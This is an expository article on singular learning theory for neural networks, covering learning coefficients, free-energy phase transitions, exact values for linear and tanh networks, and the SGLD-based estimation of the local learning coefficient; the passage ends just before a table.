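# Singular Learning Theory Applied to Neural Networks: Empirical Tests and the Steps Needed for Prediction

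## What singular learning theory says about models with redundant parameters

Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics that describes Bayesian learning in models where many parameter settings produce the same predictions. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed it since 2001 using algebraic geometry. Neural networks are such models, and deep learning researchers now use the theory to measure how complex a trained network is and to predict when one kind of solution will replace another.

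Models with redundant parameters are of interest because counting parameters fails as a measure of their complexity. Classical statistics penalises a model for each adjustable parameter because each one makes it easier to fit noise. Large networks can fit even randomly assigned labels with zero training error. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, recalls the theorem that a two-layer network with only 2n + d parameters can fit any labelling of n points in d dimensions. Yet networks of the same size, trained on correct labels, predict well on new data. A complexity measure that depends only on the number of parameters is the same in both cases. Pruning and distillation also cast doubt on parameter counting, as Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) note in *The Local Learning Coefficient*. Engineers can often delete many of a trained network's weights, or train a much smaller network to copy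 it, with little loss of accuracy.

### Regular and singular models

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions p(x | w), one for each setting w of d parameters. Bayesian learning starts with a prior, a distribution over w chosen before seeing any data, and reweights it by how well each w fits the data. The result is the posterior. Bayesian prediction averages the predictions of all parameter settings, weighted by the posterior.

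A model is regular if it is identifiable, meaning that different parameters give different distributions, and its Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. This matrix describes how sharply the predictions respond to small changes in w. When it is positive definite, changing w in any direction has a first-order effect on the predictions. A model that fails either condition is singular.

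The model y = ax₁ + bx₂ + noise, with independent inputs x₁ and x₂, is regular because every pair (a, b) gives a different function. The model y = abx + noise, a linear network with one hidden unit, is singular because different pairs, such as (1, 6), (2, 3) and (3, 2), can give the same function. The derivatives of its output with respect to a and b are bx and ax, which are proportional to each other, so the Fisher matrix has determinant zero at every point. At the origin the whole matrix is zero. If the true relation is y = noise, the perfect parameters are those with ab = 0, which form a cross made of the two axes. The excess loss is proportional to a²b². No smooth change of coordinates turns the cross into a single curve near the origin, so the origin is a singularity in the geometric sense.

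Ordinary networks contain the same redundancy. A ReLU unit outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so doubling its incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, use this rescaling to show that the Fisher information of a ReLU network is degenerate at every nontrivial setting of the weights. Some settings have further redundancy. If all of a unit's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any value without affecting the function. A simple target function leaves many units idle in this way, so the amount of redundancy depends on the data as well as the architecture.

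### The learning coefficient as a volume exponent

Let K(w) be the amount by which the population loss at w exceeds its minimum, and let V(ε) be the volume of the parameters near an optimum w* with K(w) ≤ ε. As the tolerance ε shrinks, this volume follows the law

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, a positive rational number, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. Algebraic geometers call λ the real log canonical threshold. The local learning coefficient, or LLC, is λ measured in a small ball around one parameter setting. If several optima have the same loss, the global learning coefficient is the smallest of their local ones, because the region with the smallest coefficient shrinks most slowly and ends up with nearly all the volume.

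Lau and colleagues illustrate the law with two loss functions of two parameters. For K = w₁² + w₂², the parameters within tolerance ε form a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε, so λ = 1.

For K = w₁²w₂⁴ on the square from −1 to 1, the condition K ≤ ε means |w₁| ≤ √ε / w₂². Every w₁ in the square satisfies this when |w₂| is below ε^(1/4), and the allowed range of w₁ narrows as |w₂| grows beyond that. The total area is 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2). The first term dominates for small ε, so λ = 1/4 and m = 1. At ε = 0.0001 this region still covers 19 per cent of the square, while the disc covers less than 0.01 per cent. If ε falls by a factor of sixteen, the disc loses fifteen sixteenths of its area, while this region loses only about half.

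The exponent λ is also the number of extra bits needed to specify the low-loss region each time an already small tolerance is halved, because the total number of bits is minus the base-2 logarithm of the region's share of the volume. Each halving adds one bit for the first loss and a quarter of a bit for the second.

Regular models are the special case in which K is a bowl with positive curvature in all d directions. The low-loss region is then an ellipsoid whose radii all scale as √ε, so its volume scales as ε^(d/2) and λ = d/2. Each parameter contributes one half to λ, which makes 2λ a natural effective number of parameters, though it need not be a whole number in singular models. If the prior is positive at the optimum, λ is at most d/2. But Watanabe (2024) points out in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* that Jeffreys' prior,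 a standard "objective" choice in statistics, vanishes at singularities and makes λ at least d/2.

For a loss that is a plain product of even powers, such as w₁²w₂⁴, λ is one divided by the largest exponent. Losses rarely have this form, but Heisuke Hironaka's 1964 theorem on the resolution of singularities guarantees that a suitable change of variables puts any analytic loss into this form locally. Watanabe's theory depends on this result.

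### From volume to free energy and prediction error

The free energy of a region of parameters is minus the logarithm of its total posterior weight before normalisation:

F_n = −log ∫ exp(−nL_n(w)) φ(w) dw,

where L_n is the training loss on n examples, φ is the prior density and the integral runs over the region. Low free energy means high posterior weight, and the difference in free energy between two regions is the logarithm of the odds between them.

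A rough calculation shows how λ enters. Take the factor exp(−nL_n(w*)) out of the integral, which contributes nL_n(w*) to the free energy. What remains is roughly the integral of exp(−nK(w)). The integrand is close to 1 where K(w) is well below 1/n and negligible where K(w) is well above it, so the integral is about V(1/n), which is of order n^(−λ). Minus its logarithm is λ log n. Watanabe's full result is

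F_n = nL_n(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded in probability.

The rough argument ignores the random difference between training loss and population loss. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, explains that this difference is hard to handle because the natural way of scaling it gives 0/0 on the set of optimal parameters. The scaled difference becomes well defined there only after the resolution of singularities.

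When λ = d/2, the formula reduces to the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard score for choosing between models. Murfet and colleagues observe that by this score one should almost never choose a deep network, because d is so large. But the BIC's derivation treats the posterior as a Gaussian, which requires an invertible Hessian. With λ in place of d/2, a very large network can score well.

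The theorem rests on several assumptions. The examples must be independent draws from one distribution. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) describes the extension to other data as an open research direction. The parameters must range over a closed and bounded set, and the loss must be real-analytic, meaning that it equals a convergent power series near every point. The loss of a ReLU network may not be analytic. The log-likelihood ratio between the best parameters and any others must also have a variance of at most a constant times its mean, a condition called relatively finite variance. This holds automatically in the realisable case, where some parameter setting reproduces the true distribution exactly. The theory also covers unrealisable cases, including in Watanabe's *A Widely Applicable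 Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012), but Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the variance condition is for real data. Their local version of the formula also requires that the point w* be a local minimum of the population loss and that no equally good minimum nearby be more degenerate.

The formula for prediction error follows from the one for free energy. The expected error of the Bayesian prediction, measured by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, equals the expected increase in free energy from one more example, minus a constant. That example increases the λ log n term in the free energy by about λ/n, so the expected generalisation error is λ/n plus smaller terms. If the model cannot represent the truth exactly, the error also includes the divergence that remains at the best parameters.

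This result holds for the average over the whole posterior. A single fitted parameter setting also has an error of order 1/n in the realisable case, but with a different constant, which in singular models is generally larger than λ. Murfet and colleagues compared the two in four small networks, sampling the posterior over the last two layers only. The Bayesian error constant was 9 to 58 per cent lower than the constant for the single most probable setting. In practice, deep learning uses single settings found by stochastic gradient descent. According to *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026), there is little reason a priori to expect such a search to favour singular solutions as the posterior does.

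### A switch between two solutions

The free energy formula has a consequence that regular models do not share. Suppose two regions compete for posterior weight. Region A contains a simple solution. Region B contains a more complex one, with a loss lower by 0.01 and a λ higher by 5. Leaving out the smaller terms,

F_A − F_B = 0.01n − 5 log n.

With natural logarithms, the two are equal when n / log n = 500, which happens near n = 4,170. At 1,000 examples the simple solution outweighs the complex one by a factor of about 45 billion. At 4,000 examples the factor is only about 4, and at 5,000 the complex solution outweighs the simple one by about 1,700 to 1. The change is quite abrupt, although the formula is continuous. The same reasoning applies with more regions. Watanabe shows that the total free energy is the minimum of the local ones, up to terms of order log log n, and that the posterior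 jumps from one neighbourhood to another as n grows, which he calls a phase transition.

The figure of 4,170 is approximate. The prior contributes only a constant to the free energy, but *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), which derives a similar formula for reinforcement learning, warns that such constants can play a significant role when n is low. If the constants favour region A by 5 units, the switch moves to about 4,730. The gap of 0.01 is also an average, and on any particular sample the summed gap fluctuates by an amount of order √n, which also moves the switch.

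The posterior switches from region A to region B later than would be best for prediction. If the posterior were confined to one region, the expected error in region B would be lower than in region A by the loss gap of 0.01 but higher by 5/n, so region B predicts better from about n = 500. Between 500 and 4,170 examples, the Bayesian posterior still concentrates on region A, even though it predicts worse. Watanabe makes the general point that the region with the lowest free energy need not have the lowest generalisation error.

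Here n is the number of examples, not the number of training steps. Applying the argument to a network during training requires a further assumption.

### Other measures of effective dimension

The two losses from the volume calculation separate λ from its rivals. The table gives each measure at the origin.

| Measure | w₁² + w₂² | w₁²w₂⁴ | Same after a smooth change of coordinates? |
|---|---|---|---|
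| Parameter count | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Hessian rank | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| MacKay's effective number (large n) | just under 2 | 0 | No, if the prior stays fixed |
| Flatness, as log det of the Hessian | 1.39 | −∞ | No |
| 2λ | 2 | 1/2 | Yes |

Hessian rank counts the directions in which the loss has nonzero curvature. In the mildest kind of singularity, where K is a sum of squares in some of the coordinates and does not depend on the others, λ is half the rank. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) proves more generally that λ is half the rank wherever the derivative of the map from parameters to model has constant rank over the optimal set. Where the rank drops to r at some optimum, the note gives only an upper bound, (d + r)/4, because the r curved directions contribute one half each, and each remaining direction, in which the loss vanishes to fourth order or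 higher, contributes at most one quarter. For w₁²w₂⁴, the rank at the origin is zero. Treating rank as the effective dimension would then mean that the parameters have no effect on the loss, a conclusion that Liam Carroll's tutorial *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* calls ridiculous.

It is less certain how far λ can be from half the parameter count in a real network. Murfet and colleagues estimated λ by sampling for a ReLU network with 21 parameters, where half the parameter count is 10.5. They used three target functions, built from three, four and five hidden units, and got estimates of 0.53, 0.54 and 0.56. For the five-unit target, a purely quadratic loss would give λ = 8. They conclude that the loss is far from quadratic near the optimum. This may be right, but they had no exact value to check against, and sampling error could account for part of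 the large gap. The estimates rise with the complexity of the target, as the theory implies, but the increases are smaller than most of the estimates' standard deviations.

In his work on Bayesian neural networks in the early 1990s, David MacKay defined the effective number of parameters as the sum of h/(h + α) over the eigenvalues h of the Hessian of the total loss, where α is the precision of the prior. A direction counts as nearly one parameter if the data constrain it much more tightly than the prior does, and as nearly zero if the data constrain it much less tightly. As the sample size n grows, every nonzero eigenvalue of the total loss grows too, so the sum tends to the Hessian rank and has the same fault at degenerate points. Murfet and colleagues reject measures based on the Hessian's eigenvalues for singular models for this reason.

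At finite n, however, MacKay's measure reflects how much the data constrain each direction, which λ does not. Shirodkar's *Dead Directions* (2026) separates "sloppy" directions, where the curvature is tiny but positive, from truly degenerate ones, where the divergence vanishes to a higher order 2k and the contribution to λ is 1/(2k). A sloppy direction with an average curvature of 10⁻⁶ counts in full towards λ, which describes the limit of infinite data. With 10,000 examples and α = 1, the same direction adds only about 0.01 to MacKay's number, because the data barely constrain it. Chen, Chang and Chaudhari's *Learning Capacity* (2023) proposes a related measure, which Lau and colleagues regard as a version of λ for finite n.

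Flatness is the oldest of these ideas in deep learning. A minimum in a wide, gently curved basin should generalise better than one in a narrow basin, but curvature depends on the coordinates. For the loss (ab − 1)², the settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function, yet the largest Hessian eigenvalue is 4 at the first and about 200 at the second, so the second looks about fifty times sharper. The learning coefficient λ is 1/2 at both. Rescaling a hidden unit's weights in a ReLU network can change the curvature in the same way.

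A smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse does not change λ. It multiplies small volumes near w* by a factor, the Jacobian determinant, that lies between two positive constants c₁ and c₂. The new volume of low-loss parameters therefore lies between c₁V(ε) and c₂V(ε), and constant factors do not alter λ, the exponent of ε. The log determinant of the Hessian does change, because curvature enters the volume law only through the constant c. Only the exponent in the limit of small ε is invariant, since the volume at any fixed tolerance changes with the coordinates.

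λ measures how complex a function is to implement in a given model, not how simple the function is in itself. Lau and colleagues show the difference with a one-parameter model, f = w⁸f₁ + (1 − w⁸)f₂, in which f₁ is the identity and f₂ is a random lookup table. The identity has λ = 1/2 and the lookup table has λ = 1/16, so the model is biased towards the lookup table, even though it has the longer description. Lau and colleagues think the two kinds of simplicity may be correlated in neural networks, but this does not follow from the theory.

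### From Watanabe's theorem to tests on networks

Watanabe introduced the learning coefficient in a 2001 article in *Neural Computation* and gave the full theory in his 2009 book *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*. For most of the next decade, the theory was used mainly by statisticians, who calculated λ for mixture models, Boltzmann machines and hidden Markov models, and applied Watanabe's information criterion to choose between models in fields from ecology to astronomy. In 2020, Murfet, Wei and colleagues made the case for applying the theory to deep learning. They argued that the degenerate minima of the loss both break the Gaussian approximation and explain why large networks generalise. They also listed what was missing: an account of how stochastic gradient descent relates to the posterior, a way to estimate λ in large networks, and a treatment of real data, which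 no network reproduces exactly. Lau and colleagues proposed the LLC, and a sampling method to estimate it, as a possible way to meet the second need.

Later tests of the theory differ in how specific a prediction they check, and the predictions can be sorted into three grades. A prediction of direction gives only the sign of a change. For example, as data accumulate, the posterior should move to solutions with lower loss and higher λ. A prediction of ordering ranks several solutions or networks. Lau and colleagues made this kind of comparison with ResNet18, an image classifier, and found lower LLC estimates with higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum. They compared the estimates only with one another because nobody knows the true values for that network. A prediction of numerical value gives a specific figure, such as λ = 1/4, an error of λ/n or a switch at 4,170 examples.

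Success at one grade does not guarantee success at the next. Murfet and colleagues correctly note that, for choosing between models, consistent selection matters more than the exact λ. But an estimator that returned twice the true λ for every network would rank them all correctly and, in the example above, wrongly place the switch at about 9,120 examples.

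## Learning coefficients calculated exactly or bounded for particular networks

Predicting an error of λ/n, or the sample size at which one solution replaces another, requires knowing the learning coefficient λ. Mathematicians have calculated λ exactly for a few kinds of network, using the architecture and the target function, and have proved upper bounds for several more.

### How the calculation works

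For the scalar linear network y = abx + noise with a target of zero, the excess loss a²b² is already a product of powers, so λ = 1/2. On the square from −1 to 1, the settings with a²b² ≤ ε cover an area of 4√ε + 2√ε log(1/ε), which confirms this value. The logarithm appears because a and b share the largest exponent, which makes the multiplicity m equal to 2.

Most losses need a change of coordinates first. Suppose the network has two outputs, a₁bx and a₂bx. The excess loss is then proportional to b²(a₁² + a₂²), whose second factor is a sum. Substituting a₁ = u and a₂ = uv turns the loss into b²u²(1 + v²). The factor 1 + v² is never zero, so it doesn't affect the exponent. The substitution also changes areas, so a small rectangle with sides du and dv has area |u| du dv in the old coordinates.

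Resolution of singularities repeats such substitutions until the loss is a product of powers u_j^(2k_j) and the volume factor is a product of powers u_j^(h_j), apart from factors that never vanish. Each coordinate then has the ratio

(h_j + 1) / (2k_j).

The smallest ratio is λ, and m is the number of coordinates that attain it. This rule holds because λ is also the value of z at which the integral of K(w)^(−z) first becomes infinite. In the new coordinates, the integrand contains u_j^(h_j − 2k_j z), whose integral near zero is finite only if 2k_j z < h_j + 1. In the example, b has the ratio 1/2 and u has the ratio 2/2, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1. Making the network's output zero through its first layer takes only one condition, b = 0, while doing so through the second layer takes two.

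The region where a₁ is much smaller than a₂ needs the mirror-image substitution, which gives the same ratios. Larger models need many such coordinate patches, or charts, and λ is the smallest ratio on any of them. A calculation that omits some charts can overestimate λ but cannot underestimate it.

### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices, with no nonlinear function between them. Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the learning coefficient of these networks in 2024, and *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2025) restates and extends it. The formula assumes Gaussian noise and a true function that is a linear map of rank r.

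Call a layer's width minus r its surplus. The formula uses only the ℓ + 1 narrowest layers, chosen so that ℓ times a layer's surplus is at most the total surplus S of the chosen layers for each layer inside the group, and more than S for each layer outside it. If Q is the sum of the squared surpluses in the group and a is the remainder when S is divided by ℓ, then

λ = r(H_in + H_out − r)/2 + S²/(4ℓ) − Q/4 + a(ℓ − a)/(4ℓ),

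where H_in and H_out are the numbers of inputs and outputs. The multiplicity is a(ℓ − a) + 1. Both small cases above come out correctly.

The first term is half the number of parameters needed to specify a matrix of rank r. The other terms come from the surplus width. For three 100 × 100 matrices and a true rank of 10, the first term is 950 and the others total 2,700, so λ is 3,650. Half the parameter count is 15,000. Only the depth varies in the table.

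| Weight matrices | Parameters | Half the parameter count | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 3,987.5 |
| 3 | 30,000 | 15,000 | 3,650 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 3,177.5 |
| 90 | 900,000 | 450,000 | 2,997.5 |

Beyond 90 matrices, λ stays at 2,997.5. Adding layers thus reduces the complexity that matters for Bayesian prediction, even though every network in the table can represent the same functions. The size of the reduction depends on the true matrix. If its rank is 100, no layer has any surplus and λ is 5,000 at every depth. Adding biases to every layer raises λ by only half the number of outputs, here 50, because a change of variables combines them all into the last layer's bias.

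In *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks*, Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024) stated the result more simply: λ is half the codimension of the set of perfect parameters, meaning half the number of independent conditions that define the set's largest part. In the three-matrix example, 7,300 conditions on the 30,000 weights define that part. They also proved that the order of the layers does not affect λ when the target is zero. For example, networks with widths 10–100–100–10 and 100–10–10–100 both have λ = 50, although the first has 12,000 parameters and the second has 2,100.

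For analytic losses in general, half the codimension of the set of perfect parameters is only an upper bound on λ. For example, the loss w₁²w₂⁴ has λ = 1/4, but its perfect parameters have codimension 1, so the bound is 1/2. Deep linear networks attain the bound, which is why Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi call them "mildly singular". Researchers use these networks to test sampling methods, but such tests don't show whether a sampler can handle stronger singularities.

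Aoyagi's λ is also the smallest of the local coefficients, and a trained network may have a larger one. In *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, Muta and Imaizumi (2026) calculate local coefficients for a linear network with three inputs, two hidden units and ten outputs, where the target has rank 1 and so needs only one hidden unit. The network computes the same function whether the spare unit's incoming or outgoing weights are zero, but the local coefficient is 7 in the first case and 10.5 in the second, because the unit has ten outgoing weights and only three incoming ones.

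### Networks with one nonlinear hidden layer

Exact values are rarer for networks with nonlinear activations. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) gives an upper bound for networks with one hidden layer ("three-layer" counts the inputs and outputs). The activation must be analytic and equal zero at zero, so tanh and swish qualify but ReLU does not. For polynomial activations, the result covers only target functions that need no hidden units.

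Kurumadani presents the bound as a shopping problem, which amounts to counting items under two limits. Each item has a size equal to the order of one of the activation's nonzero derivatives at zero, so the sizes for tanh are 1, 3, 5 and so on. The number of items of each size is the number of outputs times the number of distinct products of inputs of that degree. One takes the smallest items first until their total size reaches the number of incoming weights on the surplus hidden units, or their count reaches the number of outgoing weights on those units. The last item may be taken in part. Then 2λ is at most the number of items taken plus the number of parameters in the units that the target needs.

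For a tanh network with one input, one output, nine hidden units and a target of zero, λ is at most 1.5, while half the parameter count is 9. The bound is half the number of nonzero terms in the activation's Taylor series, counted from the lowest degree up, whose degrees add up to the number of hidden units. For tanh, the degrees 1, 3 and 5 add up to 9, so three terms give a bound of 1.5. Aoyagi and Watanabe had already found that this is the exact value. With 100 hidden units, the bound and the exact value are both 5. Swish has terms of degree 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on, so with nine hidden units the count is three and a third terms, and the bound rises to about 1.67.

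If the target needs some hidden units, a surplus unit can also copy one of them. For tanh networks with one input and one output, copying gives a bound no larger than zeroing does for up to nine surplus units. With more than nine, zeroing gives the smaller bound.

With two or more inputs, the bound can exceed the exact learning coefficient. For a linear activation with d inputs, d hidden units, d outputs and a target of zero, the bound is d²/2, while the exact value for even d is 3d²/8. Kurumadani's calculation covers only the charts on which a certain matrix has full rank, and here an omitted chart has a smaller ratio.

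In July 2026, Watanabe (2026), in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning in Wide Neural Networks*, asked how λ grows with width. The model is a tanh network with M inputs, H hidden units and N outputs, and the target is again zero. If the first layer keeps its random initial weights and only the second layer learns, the model is regular and λ = HN/2. If both layers learn, then for large H

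λ ≤ α · H^(M/(M+1)) · N^(1/(M+1)),

where α depends only on M. With one input the bound grows as the square root of the width, with two inputs as the two-thirds power, and with many inputs almost in proportion to the width. For 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 hidden units, Watanabe compares 500,000 for the fixed first layer with at most 13,737 when both layers learn.

The second figure is too low to count as a proven bound at this size. Watanabe derives the formula by letting the width grow without limit while the number of inputs stays fixed, and 10,000 units is far from that limit because 100 inputs have 171,700 distinct products of degree three. The bound from which the formula starts is 170,000 at these sizes. Kurumadani's rule gives the same number, since a total of 1,000,000 allows 10,000 items that count as 1 each and 330,000 that count as 3 each. With 100 inputs and outputs, this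 bound grows by about 17 for each added unit until the width passes 500,000.

The direction of Watanabe's comparison still holds, but the proven gap is a factor of about 3 instead of 36. Watanabe also shows more generally that, for any target and any width, the expected free energy is no higher when both layers are learned than when the first is fixed at its random weights.

For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Aoyagi splits the input space into regions in which the same units are active. The network is linear on each region, and the learning coefficient λ becomes a sum of the coefficients of linear networks, one for each group of hidden units.

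### Polynomial networks

A network whose activation function raises its input to a fixed power computes polynomials. The set of functions it can compute may cross itself or have cusps. Since the learning coefficient λ falls at singular points of the parameter space, one might expect it to fall at these singular functions too.

Graziani shows in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* that a singular function that requires the whole architecture can have the same learning coefficient λ as a typical function. Let d be the number of parameters minus the number of independent rescaling symmetries. If the derivative of the map from parameters to functions has rank d at every setting that gives the function, then λ = d/2. In one example with d = 8, three families of parameter settings give the same singular function, and λ is 4.

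A crossing does not affect λ because λ depends only on how the map behaves near individual parameter settings. The branches that meet in the space of functions come from separate parts of the parameter space, and near each setting the map looks like a linear projection. At a cusp, the map's rank drops at some setting, and λ falls below d/2.

λ can also fall where the set of functions has no singularity at all. The network y = b(ax)² computes every multiple of x², and these functions form a straight line. At the zero function λ is 1/4, and at every other function it is 1/2. The cause is the map from parameters to functions, which collapses two whole lines of parameters onto zero.

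### Two theorems that do not assume Bayesian learning

Muta and Imaizumi's two theorems apply to any architecture with an analytic loss. The first states that at any local minimum of the population loss,

rank of the Hessian ≤ 2λ.

The proof uses coordinates in which the excess loss is a sum of r squares plus a nonnegative remainder, where r is the rank. If the excess loss is below ε, each of the r coordinates being squared must be small, so the volume of such parameters shrinks at least as fast as ε^(r/2), and λ is at least r/2. λ can also exceed r/2. In the network with three inputs and ten outputs, when the spare unit's incoming and outgoing weights are all zero, the rank is 12 and 2λ is 14.

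The second theorem concerns a covering number, which measures how many distinguishable functions a set contains. Consider all parameters within a distance δ of a global minimum, and the loss that each one assigns to every possible example. Let N(τ) be the number of balls of radius τ needed to cover these loss functions, where the distance between two functions is their largest difference on any example. For a suitable δ and constants L and C,

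N(τ) ≤ (1 + 2L/(τ − Cδ²))^(2λ) for every τ > Cδ².

This theorem also assumes that the model is realisable and that the covariance of the loss gradient at the minimum is at most a constant times the Hessian. The second condition holds for the usual log-likelihood losses.

Watanabe's λ/n describes the error of predictions averaged over the posterior. A covering number needs no posterior, and it limits the gap between training loss and population loss for every parameter setting in the ball at once. With high probability, that gap is at most

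96 √(2λLB/n) + Cδ² + η,

where B is the largest loss in the ball and η sets the probability. It makes no difference whether stochastic gradient descent or some other method found the setting, provided it lies in the ball.

The theorem assumes realisability, which excludes training on real text or images. It also applies only at scales above Cδ². Moving along the degenerate directions changes the loss on an example by up to about Cδ², and the theorem does not account for differences of that size. The Cδ² term remains in the error bound however large n becomes. A smaller δ reduces it, but then training must end closer to a global minimum, and the theorem does not show that it does. The constants are also large. For a network with 26 parameters, λ = 7 and L = B = 1, the first term falls below the largest possible loss only after about 129,000 examples.

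λ may also contribute little to the second theorem. Muta and Imaizumi first prove the bound with the Hessian rank as the exponent, then weaken it by replacing the rank with the larger number 2λ. They prefer λ because the Hessian eigenvalues of real networks decrease gradually towards zero, which makes the rank hard to determine, and 2λ could serve as a cut-off. In small networks with the smooth activation GELU, twice the LLC estimate was roughly an upper bound on the number of large eigenvalues. In ReLU networks, where the loss is not analytic, the results did not clearly support the claim.

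### Why there is no exact value for a transformer

Nobody has calculated an exact learning coefficient for a trained transformer. The closest result concerns low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune a large network. LoRA freezes a weight matrix and learns an update as a product BA of two thin matrices. In *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation*, Ferry, Monod and Yano (2026) show that the learning coefficient λ is usually that of a two-matrix linear network if the adapted network's output is a single number, the adapter changes that output exactly linearly, and the model is realisable.

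For a rank-8 adapter on a 1,000 × 1,000 layer, half the parameter count is 8,000. The formula gives λ = 7,968 if the ideal update has rank 8 and 3,992 if the ideal update is zero. These values hold only if every low-rank change to the layer can be detected from the data. Otherwise λ also depends on the frozen network, which determines the activations entering the layer and how strongly the output responds to changes in it. In a full transformer, all the layers change together and the output is a distribution over many tokens, and no reduction to a formula like this one is available.

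General algorithms for finding λ exactly are not practical for neural networks. In 2026, Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues published what they believe is the first deterministic algorithm that finds λ exactly for every polynomial loss in two parameters. It plots the exponents of the polynomial's terms as points in the plane and, after suitable changes of variable, finds where the diagonal meets the boundary of the region above and to the right of them. λ is the reciprocal of the coordinate at that point. For w₁²w₂⁴, the diagonal meets the boundary at (4, 4), so λ = 1/4. With more parameters, one must in general construct a resolution of the singularities explicitly, which takes too much computation to be practical even for modest polynomials.

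Mathematicians have proved more about thresholds over the complex numbers, but they cannot assume that those results hold over the real numbers. *Real log canonical thresholds and real log canonical thresholds with signs* (2026) gives examples in which the real threshold lacks properties of the complex one, such as lower semicontinuity, which prevents a small change in the function from abruptly lowering the threshold.

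A faster algorithm would still need a formula for the population loss and the exact position of a minimum. For a language model, the population loss depends on the true distribution of text, which nobody can write down. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi call exact calculation in realistic machine learning "generally impossible". Every coefficient reported for a whole transformer is a sampling estimate.

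## Estimating the local learning coefficient and checking it against known values

The usual sampling estimator for the LLC comes from Lau and colleagues. It moves the weights at random around a trained setting w* and measures the average rise in training loss. A small rise means that many nearby settings are almost as good, which corresponds to a small λ.

### From free energy to an average loss

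The free energy of a small ball around w* is nL_n(w*) + λ log n, apart from smaller terms. Solving for λ gives

λ ≈ (F_n − nL_n(w*)) / log n.

Nobody can evaluate this directly for a large network, because F_n is the logarithm of an integral over all the parameters. Lau and colleagues therefore change the problem in two ways.

They replace the ball, whose hard edge is awkward for a sampler, with a Gaussian pull towards w*. The samples then come from the localized tempered posterior,

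p(w) ∝ exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²).

A higher inverse temperature β concentrates the samples more on low-loss parameters, and β = 1 corresponds to the ordinary posterior. A higher localization strength γ keeps the samples closer to w*.

They also replace the free energy with an average loss. Write F(β) for the free energy when nβL_n takes the place of nL_n. Its derivative with respect to β is the average of nL_n over the tempered posterior. But F(β) is roughly nβL_n(w*) + λ log(nβ), and the derivative of that expression is nL_n(w*) + λ/β. Hence

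average of nL_n(w) ≈ nL_n(w*) + λ/β.

If β = 1/log n, the right-hand side is nL_n(w*) + λ log n, which is the free energy itself to leading order. Watanabe proved a rigorous version of this result for his information criterion, and Lau and colleagues apply it locally. Rearranging gives the LLC estimate:

λ̂ = nβ × (average of L_n(w) over the samples − L_n(w*)).

The formula does not require the loss to have curvature at its minimum. For example, the loss w⁴ has none, and its λ is 1/4. Samples from exp(−nβw⁴) have an average loss of exactly 1/(4nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives 1/4 at every temperature.

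Even with perfect sampling, the estimate depends on which examples happen to be in the training set. At β = 1/log n, the resulting random error is of order √(λ/(2 log n)). With a million examples, the error is about 11 for a linear network with λ = 3,650, or 0.3 per cent. For a model with λ = 1/2, it is about 0.13, or 27 per cent. More data barely helps, because the error shrinks only as 1/√(log n).

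Lau and colleagues conjecture that the Gaussian pull leaves λ unchanged under certain conditions on γ, but they do not know the exact conditions. Some condition is necessary because a Gaussian is positive everywhere, so with a fixed γ and unlimited data the posterior would concentrate in the best region of the whole parameter space, even if that region is far from w*.

### Drawing the samples

Classical samplers compute the gradient over the whole dataset at every step, which is too slow for modern datasets. SGLD computes it on a minibatch B of examples instead. One step changes the weights by

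Δw = (ε/2) · [−nβ∇L_B(w) + γ(w* − w)] + Gaussian noise of variance ε,

where ε is the step size. The whole procedure is short:

1. Record the training loss at w* and start the sampler there.
2. Draw a minibatch and record its loss at the current weights.
3. Update the weights with the formula above.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times.
5. Discard the losses from before the point where they levelled off.
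6. Average the rest, subtract the loss at w*, and multiply by nβ.

Each sampling step takes about as much compute as an ordinary training step. Lau and colleagues advise running the sampler until the loss is flat, since even a slow upward slope can mean a serious underestimate of the coefficient.

To choose ε, Lau and colleagues borrow a check from the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA). MALA proposes the same kind of move as SGLD but rejects some proposals at random, which corrects the error from taking finite steps. SGLD accepts every move, but one can still calculate the probability that MALA would have accepted it. They aim for an average acceptance probability between 0.9 and 0.95. Their written advice for reaching that range is backwards. When the average is too low, the steps should be made smaller, not larger.

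### A quadratic loss, solved exactly

On a quadratic loss, one can work out the effect of each setting without sampling. Write a for nβ. In a direction with curvature μ, the excess loss is μw²/2, and the localized tempered posterior is a Gaussian with variance 1/(aμ + γ). Multiplying the average excess loss by a and adding up the directions gives

λ̂ = ½ Σ aμ/(aμ + γ).

The sum is MacKay's effective number of parameters, with a in place of the sample size and γ as the precision of the prior. A direction contributes almost its full amount to the sum only if μ is well above γ/a.

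In this example, the loss has 1,000 parameters, with curvature 1 in 100 directions and 0.001 in the other 900. The true λ is 500 because the loss curves upward in every direction. The table gives the estimate from a perfect sampler.

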